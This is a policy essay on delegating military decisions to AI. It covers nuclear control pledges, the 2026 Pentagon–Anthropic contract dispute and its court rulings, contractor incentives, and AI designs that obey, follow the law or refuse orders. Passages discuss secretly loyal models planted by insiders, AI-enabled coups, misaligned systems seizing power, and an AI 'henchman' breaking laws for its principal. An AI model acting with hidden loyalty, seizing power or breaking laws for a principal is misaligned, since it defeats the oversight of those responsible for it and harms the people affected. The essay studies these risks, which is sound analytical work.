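This may be less worrying than it seems. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much. In a small sample of prompts, they let models reject the listed options. The models did so in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions, as a human adviser might. Staff can also ask the same question many times and treat disagreement as a sign that the model doesn't know. This takes little time, but somebody has to insist on it during a crisis.

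### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The wording of pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons matters. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

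The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect an attack, estimate its size, choose the targets for a response and draft the president's options, and the promise would still hold as long as the president picked one. If the software was wrong about the attack, a person would still make the decision, but would base it on a false alarm.

The 2022 wording goes further, because early warning and target selection both inform the decision. But it doesn't specify which actions are "critical" or how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who watches a screen and could in theory object might be enough.

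None of this wording covers conventional attacks that could lead to nuclear war. An AI system might bomb a radar because it guides enemy fighter aircraft, when the enemy also relies on that radar to warn of nuclear missiles. The enemy could reasonably take its loss as the start of a nuclear attack, even though no AI had any involvement with nuclear weapons.

The boundary between nuclear and ordinary military software is also becoming less clear. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI helping to interpret the data. The strategy includes integrating the systems that control nuclear forces. Integrating them wouldn't break either promise, but an error in ordinary military software could then reach the people who make nuclear decisions.

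The promises are political statements, not treaties, and outsiders can't easily check them. Under an earlier arms-control treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable way to inspect an AI system. A national ban, such as the one proposed in the US Senate, could bind one government, but rivals would still have to take that government's word about what its software does.

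## Why contractors and governments push for more delegation

Pressure to delegate likely comes from four sources: money, dependence on suppliers who own the software, the movement of staff between the Pentagon and industry, and fear of a faster rival. A government that cannot verify what its rivals say about their military software has a reason to speed up its own.

### Fear of a faster rival

Suppose a defence ministry sees one chance in four that its rival will hand targeting to AI. If only the rival does so, the ministry expects to lose 100 units. If the ministry delegates, it would lose 20 units to accidents whatever the rival does. Its average loss from waiting is 25 units, so it delegates. If the rival makes the same calculation, both suffer the accidents and neither gains a lead. They would be better off if each could prove that it was waiting, but neither can.

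Such fears can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians and Air Force officers believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had revealed only a handful ready to fire, while the United States was already building hundreds. Today's fear has some basis, since China openly plans for what its military calls "intelligentized" warfare. But American officials know much less about Chinese targeting software than they could learn about missile silos from satellite photographs.

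Fear also shortens the time for testing. The AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 set a goal of having new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A month is little time to learn how a model behaves in a war, and the next model may be released before the tests are finished.

Ordering the military to field autonomous systems quickly doesn't always work. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years to offset China's larger forces. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

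The same fear can also be a reason to tolerate a supplier's limits. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials told a federal appeals court that punishing the AI company Anthropic for its restrictions could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

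### What the money does and doesn't explain

*The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been spending "tens of billions of dollars" on new technologies, though that covers more than AI. Its requests for autonomous weapons have grown fast. For fiscal year 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. For fiscal 2027 it asked for about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, an office with a budget of roughly $226 million the year before.

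The $54.6 billion request for 2027 is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but contractors may not receive that much. Nearly all of it depended on a special budget bill outside the annual defence budget, and at the end of November 2026 Congress was still trying to avoid a government shutdown. Congress had earlier approved a far smaller sum. A July 2025 law added about $150 billion for defence, of which roughly $1 billion went to a programme for buying cheap attack drones.

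Contract values also need careful reading because they are usually ceilings on spending. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, and the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software over ten years. The government doesn't have to spend the full amount in either case.

A contract has more influence over a supplier that has little other business. Palantir got more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments, so it would find it very hard to refuse them. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but the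 greater danger was that other customers would leave too. It told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### What the Pentagon can't see in software it rents

When the Army buys a howitzer, its mechanics can take it apart, but a supplier of commercial software normally licenses its use and keeps the source code. Palantir owns the platform behind the Maven Smart System. Under an ordinary commercial licence, the Pentagon could see which data went in and which targets came out, but it could not read the code in between. If officers wanted the system to apply more scrutiny to every site near a school, they would have to use a setting Palantir had already built, or ask for one and wait.

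The Pentagon can still test software it can't read. If testers run 3,000 cases without a failure, they can be about 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But this applies only to cases like the ones they tested and to that version of the software. An update could improve average performance and still introduce a new kind of mistake, so testers have to start again after each one.

In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that a prototype battlefield network, built by the weapons maker Anduril with Palantir and other firms, was a "black box" because the Army could not control who saw what, observe what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Army officials later said that the firms had dealt with the main problems. This suggests that a determined customer can get a rented system changed if someone notices the problems.

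A language model is harder still to evaluate, because even its maker can't fully explain how its billions of internal numbers produce an answer. In July 2026, government lawyers defending the exclusion of Anthropic argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). But they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If they are right about how little the Pentagon can evaluate, it has reason to be cautious about every such model, including the ones that replaced Anthropic's.

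The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give an unusually clear account of who controls what once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model for the Pentagon's use:

| Action | Pentagon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| See the questions staff ask | Yes | No |
| Test a new model before use | Yes, along with cloud providers | No, it only responds to feedback |
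| Change a model already in use | No, it needs a replacement | No, it has to train a replacement |
| Shut it down | Yes | No |
| Enforce the limits on use | Only by policing itself | Only through the contract |

So the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for the next model, but it can run the current one without Anthropic's permission. It would be more dependent on a service that the supplier could switch off. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, which meant that a private citizen decided whether an ally's military operation could go ahead.

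Dependence also grows with use. Staff learn one system, connect other programs to it, and stop practising the old procedures. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, it gave its staff 180 days to do so. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed. A customer that can't stop using a product during a war will find it hard to bargain over safety, price or access to the code.

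### People who move between the Pentagon and industry

Many officials who buy weapons later work for the firms that sell them. GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Pentagon in 2019. The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went on to work for the arms industry.

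Technology executives also move into government. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, was formerly an executive at Uber. In June 2025 the Army made four current or former technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The Army wanted technical advice that it could hardly get from career officers.

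An officer who hopes to join a contractor in two years has a reason not to criticise it harshly now. The law bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but they can still advise a firm on how to win Pentagon business. Counts of officers who join contractors don't show that anyone bought a system because of a future job, since officers who believe in autonomous weapons may go to work for the firms that make them for that reason.

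Not all former officials push for more delegation. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The influence of former officials is probably the weakest of the four mechanisms for explaining the push to delegate to AI in particular, but it helps to explain why the Pentagon usually has people who want to buy more.

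### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. By January 2026 the terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

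In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language.

Hegseth made the demand a general rule on 9 January 2026. In a section of his memorandum titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Under this term, a supplier may not forbid any military use of its AI that the law permits.

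In refusing, Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, especially with data the government can buy without a warrant. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

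In a February statement quoted by WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore about who could rule these uses out, and perhaps about how to define them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military could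 not do without it.

On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

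The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo from Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would work poorly in a battle, though Anthropic had offered it as a way to relax the limit.

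On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the concern was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

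On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply-chain risks. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use. Lin also noted that in the spring officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. She found those discussions hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

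The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

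Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority in Washington could therefore accept that Anthropic meant no harm and still find that it posed a risk. The two courts also disagreed about the facts and gave different reasons for the same events.

The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin, however, had found that the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked to fix them. In her account, an Anthropic executive had questioned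 the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

Still, a model can refuse a task even when its maker wants it to comply. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, described "a spectacular overreach".

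The ruling could affect many other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by a law firm critical of the decision, asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The former officials who supported Anthropic made a similar point about safeguards. If the Pentagon can designate a firm over any limit it dislikes, firms have a reason not to set limits.

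Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. The court appears not to have announced a decision by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

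The two sides no longer describe the same dispute. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits are much wider than the two that, according to the court record, the company refused to drop. Michael may have been referring to other terms of service, but he didn't say which.

### What other suppliers accepted

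OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", according to extracts the company published in February 2026. Under the agreement, the AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is the Pentagon's loosely worded directive on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can change this limit by rewriting the directive, without amending the contract.

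After criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI announced stronger terms on surveillance in early March. The new terms forbid the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This is stricter than "any lawful use", since buying such data may well be legal. The word "intentional" leaves room for dispute, because a program that searches foreign messages will also find American ones.

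Google went further towards the Pentagon's position. Its agreement for classified work allows "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported in April 2026. The contract says that the parties don't intend the AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Ignoring a statement of intent may be embarrassing, but such a statement is much harder to enforce than a ban. Musk's xAI also accepted all lawful uses.

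A contract limit helps only if somebody can find out when the customer breaks it. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it could not have known if an officer had ignored the two limits. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep security-cleared engineers involved. If this works as described, OpenAI can check more than Anthropic could, even though its written limits are weaker. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they can't inspect the filters or see what the engineers see.

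Engineers with clearances who found a violation on a classified network could also tell their employer only as much as its clearances allowed, and they could not tell the public. Outsiders can more easily discover violations when the work is not secret. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200 after journalists revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company had not discovered this by monitoring its customer's data.

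The government version of Claude records a risk score for each question staff ask it, and these scores could be used for a check. Anthropic can't read them, but a government inspector could if someone with the authority to do so asked for them.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's directors. If each supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to know five companies' terms of service before using five programs in one operation. A firm could also change its mind during a war or impose limits that its current supporters would hate. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon in this dispute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI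 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

This argument is persuasive against letting a company approve individual operations, but less so against a limit that both sides know about before they sign. Armies already accept such limits on hardware. A manufacturer can say that a helicopter can't safely carry more than ten tonnes without being accused of seizing command. Amodei's claim that Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare is similar, and the Pentagon could test it. His objection to mass surveillance is partly moral, and testing the software can't settle that part.

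The Pentagon's position also doesn't specify who would stop unlawful uses. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and in secret programmes a court may not hear of their decision for years. The NSA's watch lists ran for six years before an attorney general questioned them. "Any lawful use" is a strong limit when the law is clear and officials obey it, but it hardly restricts uses the law doesn't address.

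The firms argue that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. They are right about surveillance, but that doesn't mean a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's two limits were narrow and, by its own account, reflected its values as well as its tests. Its successors may have other values. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms. Voters had no say in either company's decision. Private limits also apply only to the firm that sets them, so the government can avoid them by changing supplier.

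Despite their quarrel, the Pentagon and the firms both said in February that they did not want mass surveillance of Americans. A clear law against it would give the Pentagon a rule made by elected officials and give the firms the protection they say is missing. Until Congress passes one, the limit depends on a contract that the government can refuse to sign. The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also addresses contracts that restrict how agencies use AI, but a president can withdraw it at any time.

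### Contractors who refuse

In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon demanded fewer limits and Anthropic refused. Critics of the military-industrial complex usually describe the opposite, with contractors pushing for more delegation and the Pentagon giving in. Google had also resisted earlier. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

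These refusals suggest that money isn't the only motive, but they were limited. Anthropic refused two uses but allowed offensive cyber operations and kept supplying Claude for classified work. Google returned to military work within a few years. Both companies earned most of their money elsewhere, which made it easier to refuse. No company like Palantir has turned down the Pentagon over how it would use the company's main product.

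Refusal may also have little effect on what the military gets. Palantir and other firms took over Maven after Google left, and OpenAI had an agreement on the day that Anthropic lost its own. The Pentagon needs only one company to accept. If five companies could each build a suitable system, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous use, the chance that all five would refuse is about 33%. With ten companies, it is about 11%. Each supplier that considers refusing knows that a competitor may take the work.

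Eisenhower's warning didn't depend on anyone plotting, so it fits these facts better than contractors' greed does. Fear of China gives the Pentagon a reason to hurry, competition makes most suppliers reluctant to object, and dependence makes it hard to stop later. A government can therefore delegate more than many of its officers and engineers think wise, even when some of its suppliers refuse to help.

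## What is lost when the force cannot refuse an order

The companies that build military AI can decline the work, but a government can usually find another supplier. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can also refuse, and a ruler who wants to use force on his own people has always needed many of them to draw up lists, drive lorries, guard prisoners and perhaps shoot. If machines did all of this, the ruler would no longer have to worry about whether people would obey.

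O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the army, the police and the civil service. Workers outside government can also make a seizure of power less profitable by resisting it. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and expect obedient AI agents to weaken it.

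Besides conscience, people may refuse an order because they have friends in the crowd or fear a trial if the government falls. An AI agent can't go to prison, and replacing an official with one can also leave victims with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI runs the prison and forges the same note, he can't sue the AI because it isn't a legal person, and he can't sue the state either if it has strong immunity from lawsuits.

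### What happened when soldiers refused

In May 1989 the Chinese government decided to send the army against protesters in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. In a recording of his court martial that appeared online in late 2025, he says he thought the protests called for a political solution, and that whoever carried out the order might go down in history as a hero or as a criminal. His refusal did not save the protesters. The government gave his troops another commander, and on the night of 3 June they forced their way in from the west, killing many civilians. Estimates of the death toll in Beijing range from several hundred to more than 2,000. Xu went to prison for five years.

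Four months later, on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, whose leaders had publicly supported the crackdown in Beijing. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, though some militiamen had refused to turn out. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, rang Berlin for instructions. When he got no clear answer, he let the march pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

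No order to shoot came in Leipzig, so nobody there disobeyed one. Officials in Leipzig and Berlin were reluctant to take responsibility for giving one and probably doubted that all their men would obey it. An automated force with standing instructions to break up illegal marches might have acted while Hackenberg was still waiting for a call back from Berlin.

Soldiers can thwart an order without refusing it, by carrying it out slowly. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly but did not press hard, and its members voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Engineers would normally treat such behaviour in a machine as a fault and fix it.

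The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam is evidence against relying on soldiers' consciences. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers. A few soldiers held their fire, but many took part and nobody on the ground stopped them. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. His report helped end the killings that day. The victims were foreigners, so My Lai doesn't show how soldiers would treat their own people, but it does show how rare people like Thompson are. A machine that strictly followed the laws of war would have refused the orders that most of these soldiers obeyed.

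Refusal failed in Beijing but can still matter, and some rough arithmetic helps to explain why. If an operation needs ten officers and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. A government that can replace anyone who refuses will still fill the ten posts, after two or three refusals on average. But each refusal takes time to deal with, and in a crisis a few hours can decide the outcome. Each refusal also means that more people learn what the government is planning.

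If copies of one AI model fill ten military posts, and the model has a 20% chance of refusing an order, all ten will obey 80% of the time and all ten will refuse the other 20%. A joint refusal would be a stronger check than a refusal by any single general, but the leader could reword the order and try again within seconds, without anyone else finding out.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed study of how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. It identifies three risk factors, and military AI plays a different part in each.

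The most direct risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and would then no longer need human support for a coup. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Another risk is secret loyalty, in which someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve its official owner. An army could buy autonomous robots that pass every security test and obey its daily orders, then take part in a coup. No such case in a military system is publicly known, but the Pentagon has difficulty examining software that it rents, which makes this risk harder to rule out.

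A few executives or officials with exclusive access to very powerful AI could use it to plan a coup, design new weapons or break into the existing armed forces' computer systems. The military AI would not need any hidden loyalty to them, because they could take control of it or build something stronger.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If two firms with separate staff built the army's robots, someone who corrupted one firm would control only part of the force.

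The study assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people and, in some scenarios, large numbers of robots that work without human crews. Today's drones still need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people can refuse orders. The danger is therefore much smaller now than it could become, though it could grow well before every soldier has been replaced.

The safeguards also have problems. Sharing a powerful system with more groups makes it harder for one person to monopolise, but gives thieves more places to steal it from. A rule against helping with a coup works only if the AI can recognise one. Yoon claimed to be using a constitutional power, and an AI that received his orders would have had to decide within minutes whether he was abusing that power.

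In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempted an AI-enabled coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because he would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. If so, even a would-be dictator has a selfish reason to keep some human soldiers, but he might not realise this in time.

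The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, includes a related safeguard. Anthropic reasons that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and it wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people might have done. The constitution sets out what Anthropic intends for its general-use models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so it is weak evidence of how a military system would respond to a real order.

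### One order, four designs

An AI that obeys every order will serve a leader who turns it on the country's own people. But designers who let it refuse take a decision away from the people in charge, who may be an elected government with a good reason for the order. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. A general with a perfectly obedient army is in control, for example, but the citizens may not be.

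Human armies expect obedience in nearly all cases. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so soldiers disobey at their own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a plainly illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Even this exception is politically sensitive. When six Democratic members of Congress told troops in a November 2025 video that they could refuse illegal orders, President Trump accused the lawmakers of sedition.

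Suppose that 20,000 people attend a peaceful protest, and a commander orders a military AI to identify and track them all. It has access to location data that the government bought from a broker. The designers could have built the AI in any of these four ways:

- It obeys the commander. It begins matching phones to names at once, and the only check is the commander's own judgment.
- It obeys the law as it reads it. It finds the Pentagon rule that military intelligence units may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor protest, and refuses. The commander then adds that foreign agents may have organised the march. Counterintelligence is a permitted purpose, so the AI has to judge whether he means it.
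- It refuses a short fixed list of acts. If the list covers only killing civilians and helping with a coup, the AI starts tracking. If the list also covers tracking people for attending a protest, the AI refuses, even when the commander mentions foreign agents.
- It requires a second human authority, such as a judge, to approve the order. The AI does nothing until the judge has answered.

The table also includes a case in which a bomb has exploded in the crowd, so investigators have good reason to look for some of the phones. The fixed list is assumed to forbid tracking protesters.

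| Design | Peaceful protest | Commander suspects foreign agents | Bomb explodes in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the commander | Tracks everyone | Tracks everyone | Tracks everyone |
| Obeys the law as it reads it | Refuses | Depends on its reading | Probably tracks some, perhaps with a warrant |
| Refuses a fixed list | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Needs a second authority | Waits for the judge | Waits for the judge | Waits for the judge |

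The fixed list is the easiest restraint to test, because engineers can give the AI thousands of versions of a forbidden order and count how often it complies. It is also the most rigid, and after the bombing it would hold up an investigation that most of the protesters would want. A commander could try to get around it by asking for "all phones within 500 metres of the square between two and five o'clock", which doesn't mention a protest and is close to what detectives would ask for after a bombing. The AI would need to understand the purpose of the request as well as its wording.

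A second authority can tell the two requests apart and approve a narrow search after the bombing. But this safeguard depends on who is chosen as judge. If the leader who gives the order also appoints a judge who approves everything, the force will still carry out every order, after a delay.

For an order like this one, a fixed list for the gravest acts and a second authority for the rest would probably work better than either alone. The list would still hold if the leader controlled the second authority, and the second authority could deal with cases nobody foresaw when the list was written. Neither would help if the leader could have the AI retrained, so who has the power to change the design matters as much as the design.

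### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues defend a version of the design that obeys the law. They contrast two kinds of AI agent, both loyal to a principal, the person they work for. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this helps its principal and it expects to get away with it, while a law-following AI refuses to serve its principal by illegal means. The henchman weighs a legal penalty against what it would gain by breaking the law, much like the machine that broke the law whenever a penalty of 7 points was too small to deter it.

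Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, engineers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code, because language models can already read laws with some reliability. An agent could find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would impose duties on the agent without giving it any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and care most about core parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules against harming others. For sensitive government work, they want proof of compliance before deployment, because official immunity often makes it hard to punish the state afterwards. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the agent should obey the law even when instructed not to.

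One attraction of this approach is that elected legislatures make the rules, which largely answers Hegseth's complaint that nobody elected the directors of an AI company. The approach also leaves the government free to use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues generally prefer this to banning AI agents from government, although they accept that a ban might sometimes be right. They expect governments to need trusted AI to supervise other AI that people can no longer check unaided.

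A military AI would serve a commander, and the law matters most when his preferences conflict with those of the people he wants to track. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early sketch of the idea that AI should follow the law, doubted that this would add much. The reader argued that an AI that follows human preferences will already comply with any law that is a good idea in all circumstances. That is reasonable for an AI that serves everyone's preferences, but not for one that serves a commander's.

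A harder problem is how the AI should decide what the law is. If it relies on its own reasoning, it may reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer would accept and then act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it instead predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences. Otherwise, the AI could count an illegal act as lawful because it expected to bribe the judge or win a presidential pardon. Many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, so the AI would have little to base a prediction on.

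The president can also settle disputed questions of law for the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an AI to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation. Some of the office's opinions are secret. In 2010 it concluded in a memo that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials considered an al-Qaeda leader. A federal court dismissed his father's lawsuit that December, and a drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. The public did not see the memo until 2014.

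An AI that accepted the memo would have obeyed the order, though it might have refused if it had relied on its own reading of the law. Lawyers still disagree about the memo's conclusion. Either way, an AI that must accept secret legal opinions is only as independent as the lawyers who write them, and the president can choose those lawyers.

A government can also change the law. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Adolf Hitler had at least 85 people killed, including rivals in his own party. On 3 July his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal as self-defence by the state. The cabinet could pass laws on its own because parliament, under heavy intimidation, had given it that power the year before. A law-following AI would have had good grounds to refuse to carry out the killings on 30 June. If the cabinet had passed the law a week earlier, the AI would have needed some principle above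 ordinary statutes to justify refusing. It could appeal to the constitution, but it would then have considerable power to decide whether the government's laws were valid.

The courts could also gain too much power. If every government AI followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could overnight change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but the panel's rulings would still affect every system at once.

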